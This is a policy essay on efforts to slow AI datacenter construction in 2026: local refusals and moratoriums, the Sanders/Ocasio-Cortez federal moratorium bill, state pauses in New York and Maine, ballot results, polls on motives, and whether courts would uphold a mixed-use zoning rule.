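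Dollar values are a poor measure of lost computing power. Two Virginia projects on Data Center Watch's early list cost about $10 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate Relae's $64 billion would be 6.4 GW. Epoch AI's usual figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, which includes the chips, would make it about 2 GW. Developers broke ground on 8.4 GW in the same three months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which tracks construction from satellite images. Opponents are therefore stopping a substantial amount, though a proposed datacenter is far less certain to be completed than one already under construction.

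Counts of refusals can also exaggerate how much construction was prevented, because companies apply for more sites than they need. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires*, a guide for councils that want to restrict datacenters, warns that companies pursue several sites at once so they can use another if one council refuses. If a company applies in three counties to build one campus, the campus may still be built after two refusals.

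But no count includes the projects that companies never propose. Potomac Local's *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Stafford County, Virginia, had gone nine months without a new application after adopting stricter rules. Governments elsewhere now adopt restrictions before any developer has arrived, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Some of these places would never have attracted a datacenter, so the number of lost projects could be large or close to zero.

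### Why some datacenters move more easily

Datacenters crowd into places like Loudoun County and Singapore partly because distance adds delay. This is also one reason companies that can't get into Singapore favor nearby Johor. Cloud companies often keep copies of a customer's data in several datacenters and wait for each copy to confirm a change before treating it as final. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the buildings are 100 kilometers apart, the round trip makes every change take at least a millisecond. Banks, games and video calls also work better with servers near the people using them.

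The chips that train an AI model have to be close to each other, because thousands of them exchange partial results many times a second, but they don't have to be near users. The finished model is a file that a fast connection can copy to another continent within hours, so a company can train anywhere with enough power and a good fiber line. An ordinary chatbot can also run far from its users, but spoken conversation and robots are more sensitive to delay, and some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders. CBRE expects such uses to create demand for datacenters of about 25 to 75 MW closer to users, according to Data Center Frontier.

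Most of the datacenters in Northern Virginia, Singapore and Dublin do work that is harder to move than frontier training. If restrictions there moved some of it anyway, they would presumably move frontier training more easily. JLL's figures fit this. Three-quarters of the capacity under construction in North America is now in what Steele calls frontier markets, such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana. Texas has 26 GW built or under construction, and Virginia has 13 GW.

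Power is usually the scarcest resource in a new location. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that companies have asked American utilities to connect more than a terawatt of large new loads, though most of these requests are speculative. Finished buildings with power are scarce, and tenants have already claimed 95% of the capacity under construction. A council sets a company back more by refusing a site with a signed grid connection, which may take years to replace, than by refusing one of the many speculative projects. If a company has more sites than chips, it loses nothing when one site is late, as long as it can install the same chips elsewhere.

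A company that builds abroad also risks losing its supply of advanced AI chips, because the US government controls their export. The government issued a rule in January 2025 that would have limited how many Malaysia could buy, then withdrew it that May. The company also has to trust the host country not to seize its hardware or steal its models. In the Gulf, Iran has publicly threatened AI datacenters, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, and by one estimate the price of war insurance had risen nineteen-fold.

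These last details come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that also models the profits of a 100 MW datacenter in ten countries. A year's delay would cost an American datacenter about $550 million over its lifetime, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million. A company should therefore accept much more expensive power elsewhere if it can open a year sooner. By the same logic, it will stay and fight for its first site if moving would take longer than winning.

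### When many places refuse at once

John McWilliams, head of datacenter research at Cushman & Wakefield, said in June 2026 that new local rules are "directing growth, not preventing it" (CoStar's *Voters have started to ban data centers. Developers are responding*). He added that regulation and local opinion now help decide where companies build. Developers have turned to rural land, existing industrial buildings and friendlier towns. Some choose county land outside any city so that no city council can vote on the project.

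Knuhtsen and colleagues give the best evidence for his view. They forecast datacenter capacity for investors by checking local filings and satellite images site by site. In the six months to June 2026, other outlets were reporting that half of the year's American projects faced delay or cancellation. Over the same period, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their year-end forecast by about 1% for capacity that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for rented capacity. Most canceled projects had no equipment on order and would not have opened in 2026 anyway. The estimate of half came from the data firm Sightline Climate, which had found no sign of construction at up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)).

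The stable forecast is less reassuring for later years, because projects due in 2026 mostly had approval before the opposition became strong, and a refusal in 2026 would reduce capacity in 2028 or after. Knuhtsen and colleagues also dismissed moratoriums because the places that had adopted them had almost no datacenters, which was a fair point in June. Since then, Loudoun has paused most of its decisions, and New York has suspended state environmental permits for datacenters of 50 MW or more. Hillsboro, Oregon, one of CBRE's eight main markets, has stopped approving new datacenters and expansions.

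Refusals add up in a way that is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company applies to one place at a time, each refusal costs it six months, and each place refuses with probability r. The expected delay is

6r/(1 − r) months.

If one place in five refuses, this is six weeks. If half refuse, it is six months, and if four in five refuse, two years. Applying to three places at once protects the company well when refusals are rare. The chance that all three refuse is under 1% when r is 20%, but about 51% when r is 80%. The formula treats all places as alike, although companies pick friendly ones first and can offer a reluctant council better terms. But it shows why both sides can be right, since restrictions in a few places mostly redirect construction, while the same restrictions in most suitable places would delay it considerably.

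The area around Washington is closest to that point. By the summer of 2026 Montgomery, Frederick, Baltimore and Prince George's counties in Maryland had all paused new datacenters, and so had Front Royal, Virginia (Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026)). Chesapeake, Virginia, had put off reviewing applications for eight months and Suffolk had stopped taking them (Virginia Mercury's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026)). A developer leaving Loudoun might have looked south to Stafford, where companies want to build 48 datacenters on more than 1,400 acres of mostly rural land, but county staff recommended refusing the rezonings (Potomac Local's *Stafford cancels today's (Oct. 14, 2026) Planning Commission meeting* (2026)). Companies can still avoid these restrictions by going to another region, but a company that needs to be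 near its Virginia datacenters has fewer choices every month.

Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico met obstacles over both its air permits and its gas pipeline. The campus was to run on its own gas plants, and the company sought air permits for them as two smaller sources, each just under the limit for stricter rules. State regulators doubted that the plants would stay under the limit, received about 7,155 public comments and put off their decision. In April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it about two years later, in 2029. They conclude that local opposition seldom kills a well-funded project but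 adds months at each stage.

Construction figures show no lasting national slowdown so far. Cleanview found that developers started 28% less capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than in the record second quarter. The third-quarter total was still 55% higher than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. One of the largest starts was a 461 MW building at the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where the local board had voted against the rezoning a year before. But nine states, with 41% of planned US datacenter capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. If all nine states stopped construction at once, companies could not quickly shift that much capacity elsewhere, because the sites with power in other states already have tenants.

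A nationwide American delay would make foreign sites more attractive. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, mainly because a typical American project takes only about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 42 in Germany. With an extra year of delay, the United States would also fall behind Finland, Canada and India. Canada already has large projects planned in Alberta, including a $13 billion one by Meta. Some AI datacenters would move abroad, but only as fast as those countries could supply power and the US government allowed chip exports.

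## The campaign for a national moratorium and the 2026 votes

A national moratorium would stop companies from escaping one state's restrictions by building in another. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026, partly because Sanders fears that people could lose control of AI. By November, voters and governors in many states were backing their own restrictions, mostly because of electricity bills, water and pollution.

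### What the federal bill would halt

More than 230 organizations had already asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*. Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), covers any datacenter that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale," which it doesn't define. It also covers any datacenter, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 MW and has equipment typical of AI, either racks designed to receive at least 20 kW each or liquid cooling for individual components.

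The equipment tests separate AI from ordinary computing fairly well, since Nvidia's AI racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, far above the limit, while ordinary racks are below it. However, some liquid-cooled supercomputers at government laboratories also draw more than 20 MW, so the bill would probably prevent the laboratories from replacing them too.

The 20 MW threshold is low for frontier AI, since it allows fewer than 200 of those Nvidia racks. A company couldn't get under it by dividing a campus into smaller buildings, because the bill counts adjoining sites under common control as one. To match Abilene's 1.2 GW, a company would need about 60 sites in different places. Even those might count as AI datacenters once they ran models at scale.

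Most local restrictions exempt projects that already have approval. The federal bill has no such exemption, so construction could not "commence or proceed" until the moratorium ended. Work would stop on half-finished campuses, and companies would run short of compute within months instead of a year or two later. The bill also forbids upgrades to existing AI datacenters. If that includes replacing old chips with new ones, the bill would come much closer to the total freeze the AI Futures Project simulated than a plain construction ban would.

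The bill would also make it hard for companies to take their chips abroad. It would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI datacenters to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American pause. Hardly any country has such laws, and the United States doesn't either, so the export ban would be nearly worldwide. It would hurt allies that have no wish to race anyone, but it answers the objection that a national halt would just move construction to the Gulf or Canada.

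Enforcement is less developed. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI datacenter's energy and water use, finances and jobs, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. These reports would also help verify any later international agreement. But the moratorium has no fines or prison terms of its own for a company that keeps building, so the secretary could only make future permits depend on compliance.

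### What would end the pause

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met the bill's conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity." The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New datacenters could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the affected communities could refuse them.

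From the start, Sanders gave loss of control over AI as a reason for the bill. In a video before he introduced it, he warned that superintelligent AI could become independent of its makers and threaten the human race. At the launch he said that AI would affect jobs, privacy and "our very survival as human beings on this planet," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out. Most of the other warnings in the findings are about jobs.

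The conditions do little to address the fear of superintelligence. Only the pre-release product review deals with it, and a company could avoid that review by training a dangerous model on its existing machines and using it for its own research without releasing it. Congress could therefore meet every condition while work on superintelligence continued. Sanders's later bill with Casar would fill this gap by banning superintelligence outright. Other conditions, read strictly, are impossible to meet. For example, no law can ensure that AI never displaces a worker. In practice Congress would decide when it had done enough, and it could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

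The bill is a conditional pause that people in both camps can support for different reasons. It would give people who want superintelligence built later more time, though it doesn't require a safety test before the pause ends. People who never want it built would get a halt that may last a long time if Congress can't agree on the terms for lifting it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the purpose as slowing AI so that democracy can catch up, which is closer to "later."

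### Progress in Congress

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeats most of Sanders's list of safeguards but replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability," though she still speaks of existential harm to society in the announcement. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the two bills as the same and shows no action on either beyond referral to committees.

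Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A week later, the committee was preparing to vote on datacenter energy legislation that did not include a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

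The midterm elections renewed the push for the bill. On November 17, several House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass it at a press conference outside the Capitol, Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), but most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump wants more datacenters and could veto the bill.

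Unless Trump changes his mind, a national moratorium probably has to wait until 2029. By the forecasters' most recent dates, that would be late, possibly after AI had taken over much of AI research. A three-year campaign could still influence what the next president does, but people who expect superintelligence before then can't rely on it.

Congress is much more united on electricity costs. In September the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which wouldn't halt construction but would have state regulators consider making large datacenters pay for the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked the bill. Critics had called it symbolic because the states wouldn't have to adopt anything. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat on the Energy and Commerce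 Committee, plans a "mega data center bill" for the new Congress, which wouldn't halt construction either. According to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, it would cover power costs, water, secrecy agreements and the return of farmland.

### Maine's veto and New York's two pauses

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in the spring of 2026. It would have stopped permits until November 2027. The governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project that had strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). That is a good reason for someone who thinks communities should choose, but someone who opposes datacenters because of superintelligence would object to that project as much as any other.

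New York's legislature followed on June 4, passing a bill to halt new permits for datacenters above 20 MW for one year. The bill also includes an environmental study, local hearings, labor standards and separate electricity and water rates for large datacenters, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that she wasn't considering a "flat-out moratorium," but on July 14 she imposed a weaker one herself.

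Hochul's order suspends state environmental permits for datacenters that can use 50 MW or more until a state agency completes a study of such datacenters' effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, though Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no deadline. The order exempts datacenters used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. As of November 23, Hochul hadn't signed or vetoed the legislature's bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

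The difference between 20 and 50 MW hardly matters for frontier AI, because the 28 large datacenters waiting to connect to New York's grid average about 350 MW. The more important difference is that the legislature's bill would also make datacenters produce their own energy, some of it renewable. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's approach. The group calls her pause "pretty moderate," so it is unlikely to slow the leading AI companies much.

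Hochul has also suggested that, after the pause, datacenters go only to communities that want them and developers pay those communities $1 million per megawatt, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). For a one-gigawatt campus, that is $1 billion, or about 3% of the usual $30 billion cost. The payment would cost a company roughly as much as the half-and-half housing requirement at Abilene and delay its compute by about two weeks. A town can slow a company more by refusing a datacenter altogether. In June, East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, passed a three-year moratorium to keep out what could have been a one-gigawatt datacenter, the largest in the state.

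Other states may soon join New York. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large projects on her first day in office. When four legislators proposed a moratorium there in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival," according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One of the four, Micaela Lara Cadena, suspects that her new allies who helped bring Project Jupiter, the campus for Oracle and OpenAI, to the state will weaken the rules that follow the pause. Nathan Small, an early backer of the project, says he changed his position after hearing from constituents about power prices and water.

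### The ballots of November 3

In the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on datacenters, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Nearly all the results went against datacenters. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected the restrictions. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* describes the same pattern but counts 40 jurisdictions instead of 41 measures. After the vote, Sanders called for a national moratorium "now."

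A result this lopsided is hard to dismiss as the work of a few activists, but the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Getting a measure onto the ballot is easier where opposition is already strong. Each measure also concerned construction in only one town or county, so a voter could have supported it while wanting AI to advance as fast as possible elsewhere.

### What the polls reveal about motives

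New York's polls, which WXXI News reports, suggest that opposition is wide but that few people vote mainly on it. MeriTalk gives the results of NBC's exit poll, and American Journal News those of a national poll by ABC News:

| Poll | People asked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Siena, August | New York voters | Backed Hochul's moratorium 2 to 1 |
| Siena, September | New York voters | 63% would not want a datacenter near their area after the pause |
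| Quinnipiac, October | Likely New York voters | 2% called AI datacenters the top issue in the governor's race |
| NBC, November | Midterm voters | 76% opposed new datacenters in their community; 56% called the issue a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress |
| ABC News, autumn | Americans | 72% opposed more datacenters in their community; 66% opposed more in the United States |

The 2% and the 56% come from different questions. Quinnipiac asked for the single most important issue, while NBC asked whether datacenters mattered. In the Quinnipiac poll, 22% chose the economy and 19% chose the cost of living, and some of those respondents may have been thinking of electricity bills.

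ABC's two figures are the most informative about motives, because national opposition was only six points lower than local opposition. If people objected only to noise and traffic near their homes, many would accept datacenters in other states, so most opponents evidently have some reason that doesn't depend on where they live. It could be fear of advanced AI, but it could also be climate change, water, jobs, dislike of technology companies or a belief that datacenters raise everybody's bills.

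Brookings finds that the most common worries in recent polls are environmental damage, costs and large technology companies setting up nearby. Some people also worry about jobs and the companies' power over human affairs. Legislators mostly raise the same concerns. Junie Joseph, who is drafting a moratorium for Colorado, told reporters that "the concern is not about the technology itself," according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). The model letter to Congress in Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, which supports Sanders's bill, discusses water, energy bills and the climate but does not mention superintelligence.

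Fear of advanced AI is also common, as the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence showed. But none of the polls cited here covered both superintelligence and datacenters, so they don't show whether people oppose datacenters because they fear AI, or how many would give up cheaper or better AI to slow it down. A pollster could find out by asking whether people would accept a datacenter that is silent, pays for its own power and uses hardly any water, but will train a much more capable model. If most would still refuse, they want AI itself slowed, but if most would accept, technology companies could win them over with better equipment and larger payments.

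### Whether to join the local opposition

People worried about superintelligence have argued about Sanders's bill on their forums since he announced it. Those who would join the campaign point out that residents oppose datacenters through councils and county boards, where they have power, while AI safety researchers have spent years writing technical proposals that few legislators read. "They really are just outperforming rationalists here," one participant wrote. Others think the main value of halting AI datacenters is that it would show researchers, universities and foreign governments that a large country thinks the race is dangerous, which would make further restrictions easier to pass.

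One supporter would go further and add clauses about frontier models to local datacenter bans, such as a rule that companies can't release untested models in a particular county. A county commissioner might object that this is a matter for the state. The supporter's answer was to make the companies fight the rule, because the dispute would get people thinking about untested models. This could backfire, because a judge who struck down the clause might strike down the rest of the ban too.

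A critic who shares Sanders's fears thinks the moratorium would barely slow AI, because existing datacenters would keep running. Even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. The critic also expects companies and investors to get it repealed soon. The simulations broadly support the prediction of a small delay if the freeze is short or late, but an early and lasting freeze slows AI much more. Someone who expects catastrophe might also value a few months highly. One commenter compared delay to cancer remission, which is worth having even if the disease comes back.

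The critic's bigger worry is that AI safety will become a left-wing cause. Republicans could then dismiss every later proposal, including a treaty on superintelligence, as environmentalism in disguise. The House bill's sponsors are all Democrats, which gives this worry some support. *Top Democrats call to rein in AI buildout after midterms sweep* (Giangiulio, 2026) reports that voters whose top issue was datacenters overwhelmingly chose Democrats. In the states, however, some Republicans support restrictions too. Republican Representative Nancy Mace has backed a moratorium in South Carolina, and New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, wants a pause lasting "years." Daniel Innis, a Republican state senator in New Hampshire, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that his party's position had changed as it learned more (*Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch*, 2026).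 Partisanship is therefore a real danger for a bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, but much less of one for a town's zoning code.

The most common argument in Congress against a moratorium concerns China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China. One reply on the forums was that America has enough of a lead in compute to stop for some time and stay ahead. That may be true of compute for about three years, but the American lead in models is much shorter. Sanders's export ban would slow China's chip purchases but not Chinese chipmakers.

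A unilateral halt would also leave American negotiators with less to offer, since China has less reason to accept a cap like Wenger's if the United States stops building anyway. Supporters can answer that a country is easier to believe when it says it wants an agreement if it has already stopped. The bill's findings quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who have both said they would support slowing down if others did too, but the bill alone would not produce a joint slowdown.

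Some people in the dispute would not campaign beside environmental groups because they think the complaints about water and power are wrong. They are mostly right about water at the national level. Food & Water Watch warns that AI could consume more water than 18.5 million households. At about 300 gallons a day per household, that is about 5.5 billion gallons a day, less than 2% of what the country withdraws from rivers and aquifers. A single aquifer can still run short, and a farmer near East Fishkill has had to truck in water in dry years.

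The complaint about power is much better founded than the one about water. The datacenters waiting for grid connections in New York would draw 9.7 GW, nearly as much as New York City at its peak. Many of them will never be built, but a state can't assume that when it plans its grid. People who worry about superintelligence can therefore honestly support the complaint about power and leave out the weaker claims about water.

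Another objection is that the two groups want different things. A resident who objects to noise is satisfied if the datacenter moves to another county, but the move does nothing about superintelligence and may put the datacenter somewhere with weaker laws. ABC's poll suggests that most opponents also care what happens elsewhere. Yet the politicians who represent them keep offering terms for continued construction, such as Hochul's million dollars per megawatt and Landsman's package. Many opponents may accept those terms, so the alliance could break up when companies become willing to pay.

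The critic had hoped for a bill that would make a pause respectable without becoming law. That is roughly what has happened. The bill hasn't moved in either chamber, but governors have adopted the idea of a moratorium. However, Ayotte and Haaland have mostly taken up the bill's concerns about costs and water, and have left the argument about superintelligence to Sanders.

### Objections from outside the dispute

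Brookings argues that moratoriums can't replace oversight. They may calm a community for a while, but projects already under way continue, and the pause is wasted unless officials use it to collect data, make companies disclose more and negotiate benefits for residents. This is a fair criticism of a local moratorium that simply expires. But the federal bill would stop projects under way, require regular reports and keep the pause in place until new laws are passed. Brookings also warns that a long and badly drafted ban could damage the wider digital economy.

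Jacobin's complaint that blocking datacenters gives people no more say over AI applies better to local refusals than to Sanders's bill. The bill would require the government to review AI products and would let communities vote on construction. But if Congress never passed those laws, the public would have stopped new datacenters without gaining any control over the models running in existing ones.

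The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says datacenters support everyday services such as telehealth, online classes, banking and air travel. It says a moratorium would limit internet capacity, raise prices for families and small businesses, and lead to the loss of hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the coalition credits the industry with 4.7 million jobs and $162 billion in taxes in 2023. Datacenters employ few people, so the jobs figure presumably includes jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where their workers spend money.

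The claim about internet capacity is exaggerated, because existing datacenters would stay open and companies could still build ordinary ones with less powerful racks. The claim about prices is stronger, because demand for AI would keep growing while the supply of chips did not. Companies would raise prices or ration use, and large firms would outbid schools, clinics and small businesses. Construction workers would lose jobs immediately. Voters who only want a lower electricity bill may not accept these harms, though people who think superintelligence could kill everyone will.

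Another industry-friendly answer is to charge datacenters more. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, proposed three bills the day after the midterms. Campuses of 100 MW or more would pay the full extra cost of their electricity, those with fast-tracked federal permits would get no public subsidies, and large industrial users would have to disclose their water use. The bills would address much of what Brookings lists but barely slow AI development.

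### What this means for a mixed-use rule

By late 2026, a council that wanted to stop a large datacenter often had the votes to do so openly, so it had little need for a rule about homes and shops that happened to have the same effect. A council that welcomed datacenters would have no reason to adopt such a rule. The rule is therefore most likely to matter when a moratorium is about to expire and officials must decide what comes next. At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have paused datacenters to give themselves time to write rules, according to KUNC. People who want to slow AI could propose permanent limits on power, noise and exhaust in such places, and neighbors would have their own reasons to agree. It would be much harder to persuade the 76% who don't want a datacenter in their community at all to accept homes beside the servers.

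The rule would also lack most of the value that supporters see in the federal moratorium as a signal. Other governments can understand what a senator means when he proposes to halt AI datacenters for the sake of humanity's future, but they would learn nothing about superintelligence from a requirement for ground-floor shops.

Advocates would be tempted to present the rule as housing policy, because housing is popular and local governments control it. If they told a council that the city needs homes, but had written on a forum that they chose the rule because no large datacenter could comply with it, a developer's lawyers would probably find the posts and use them in court. Housing groups would learn that their partners never expected anyone to build the homes, and might distrust the next mixed-use proposal that had nothing to do with AI.

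Advocates can check their own motives by imagining that the rule works as written, and a developer builds several thousand good apartments and opens a gigawatt datacenter campus beside them on schedule. That outcome would please someone who wanted housing, so advocates who would be disappointed because it didn't slow AI are using housing as a pretext.

Campaigners could be open about their concerns about AI, as Sanders was when he cited both extinction and unemployment in his bill. Environmental groups still supported him. A city can't copy this exactly, because an ordinance that cited superintelligence would be easier to challenge than a federal law. But a council can limit noise and power use on ordinary land-use grounds while its members say publicly that they also worry about AI. It can also pass a separate resolution asking Congress to act on superintelligence.

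## Whether courts and Congress would let such a zoning rule stand

Courts would probably uphold a mixed-use rule for datacenters if a council with zoning power defended it on ordinary grounds such as housing and noise. The same rule would be easier to attack if its stated aim were to slow AI. In the closest precedent, California halted nuclear power for a reason that federal law left to the states.

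### California's halt to nuclear plants

In 1976 California barred approval of nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They argued preemption, meaning that the law of a higher level of government overrides a state or local rule. They won before a trial judge but lost on appeal. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the halt stand. The result surprised many observers, according to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983).

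Congress can override state law by saying so. If it says nothing, a court may still find that federal regulation has taken over an entire field. A court can also find that state and federal law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

The Atomic Energy Act didn't expressly forbid states from refusing new reactors. The Court concluded that Congress had given the federal government sole control of radiation safety and left states their usual control over cost, land use and the need for power. By that reasoning, federal law would override a state halt based on safety, so California had to justify its halt on other grounds.

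A legislative committee had given an economic reason for California's halt on new nuclear plants, reporting that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related." Without a disposal site, spent fuel would pile up, and utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. The utilities argued that the law's real purpose was safety. They said it grew out of Proposition 15, a ballot measure for a similar halt, which voters had rejected in June 1976 and whose text mentioned harm to Californians. The Court declined to look for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and because California could have refused each plant separately on economic grounds. It accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose."

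The utilities' other arguments failed too. Federal regulators had decided that new plants were safe enough to build but hadn't ordered anyone to build one, so a company could obey both federal and state law. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs." The Court left it to Congress to change the division of authority if Congress disliked the result.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have let a state refuse nuclear plants for safety reasons as well. He pointed out that federal regulators don't compare the dangers of nuclear power with those of other sources, so a state that couldn't consider safety would have to choose its power supply without regard to risk. He also noted that halting new plants hampers nuclear development just as much whatever the legislators' motives. This is a good argument, but the other seven justices rejected it.

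In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three. Three of the six, led by Justice Gorsuch, thought courts should generally look at what a state did, not why. Justice Ginsburg and two others thought the ban could stand simply because federal law doesn't regulate mining on private land. Neither group overruled the 1983 decision, so motive can still matter when a state law touches something that Congress closely regulates.

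California's halt was conditional, but it was still in force forty years after the ruling because the country had no permanent repository for the waste. A pause can last a long time when nobody meets the condition for ending it, which is a caution for people who want superintelligence later and may encourage those who want it never built.

### Two reasons for the same rule

Suppose two cities require half of every datacenter project to be homes and shops. Their ordinances are identical, except that one cites housing and noise and the other cites the need to slow AI.

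Preemption should not defeat either ordinance at the end of 2026. Motive mattered in the nuclear case because Congress had reserved radiation safety to the federal government, but Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these is a statute. This conclusion is a prediction, because the nuclear cases interpret the Atomic Energy Act and don't bind a judge ruling on AI.

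If Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over AI safety, the AI ordinance would probably fall and the housing ordinance would probably survive. If Congress passed the bill by Sanders and Casar without preserving local powers, companies could argue that the new agency's authority overrides towns' attempts to slow AI. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already draws a similar line for cell towers. It leaves most decisions about their location to local governments, but forbids refusing a tower over the effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. A similar law for datacenters would let a council refuse one because of noise but not because of the risk of superintelligence.

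A more immediate problem for the AI ordinance is its weak connection to local welfare. Under *Euclid*, a zoning rule stands if its relation to public welfare is at least fairly debatable. That test is settled law and easy to satisfy, and the council could argue that human extinction would harm its residents too. But the datacenter would be just as dangerous in the next county, and one county's refusal would delay AI by a few days at most.

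State law is likely to be stricter, because states usually delegate zoning power for purposes such as local health, safety and orderly development. A state judge could hold that these purposes don't include slowing a technology worldwide, and strike down an ordinance meant to do that without considering the federal Constitution. The housing ordinance clearly serves the permitted purposes, as long as the council has some evidence that homes beside datacenters would be useful and fit to live in.

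Advocates' forum posts might hurt the zoning rule in court less than a developer would hope. The Supreme Court refused to let Proposition 15 discredit California's law, and a private person's post is even weaker evidence of a council's purpose. Statements by council members would be more harmful, especially if the city had never studied its need for housing. A judge could then reasonably suspect that the rule was arbitrary.

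### Who could adopt the rule

A city or county can adopt a mixed-use rule only if its state lets it zone. Texas gives most of its counties no general zoning power, so much of the land outside its cities is unzoned. When Hood County, Texas, considered a moratorium, a state senator wrote that the county lacked the authority and threatened legal action, and the commissioners rejected the proposal, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). In other states, some rural counties have the power to zone but have never used it. If only cities adopted a mixed-use rule, the largest datacenter campuses could still be built on unzoned land.

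A state legislature could close that gap by requiring every locality to adopt the rule or by setting a statewide standard for datacenter sites. It could also forbid the rule, since state law generally prevails over a conflicting local ordinance. Over two years, at least nine states considered 12 bills to curb local control of datacenters and AI, and West Virginia passed such a law, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*. Several of the bills would establish a "right to compute" and follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), states have overridden local zoning to get housing built but probably won't do the same for something as unpopular as datacenters.

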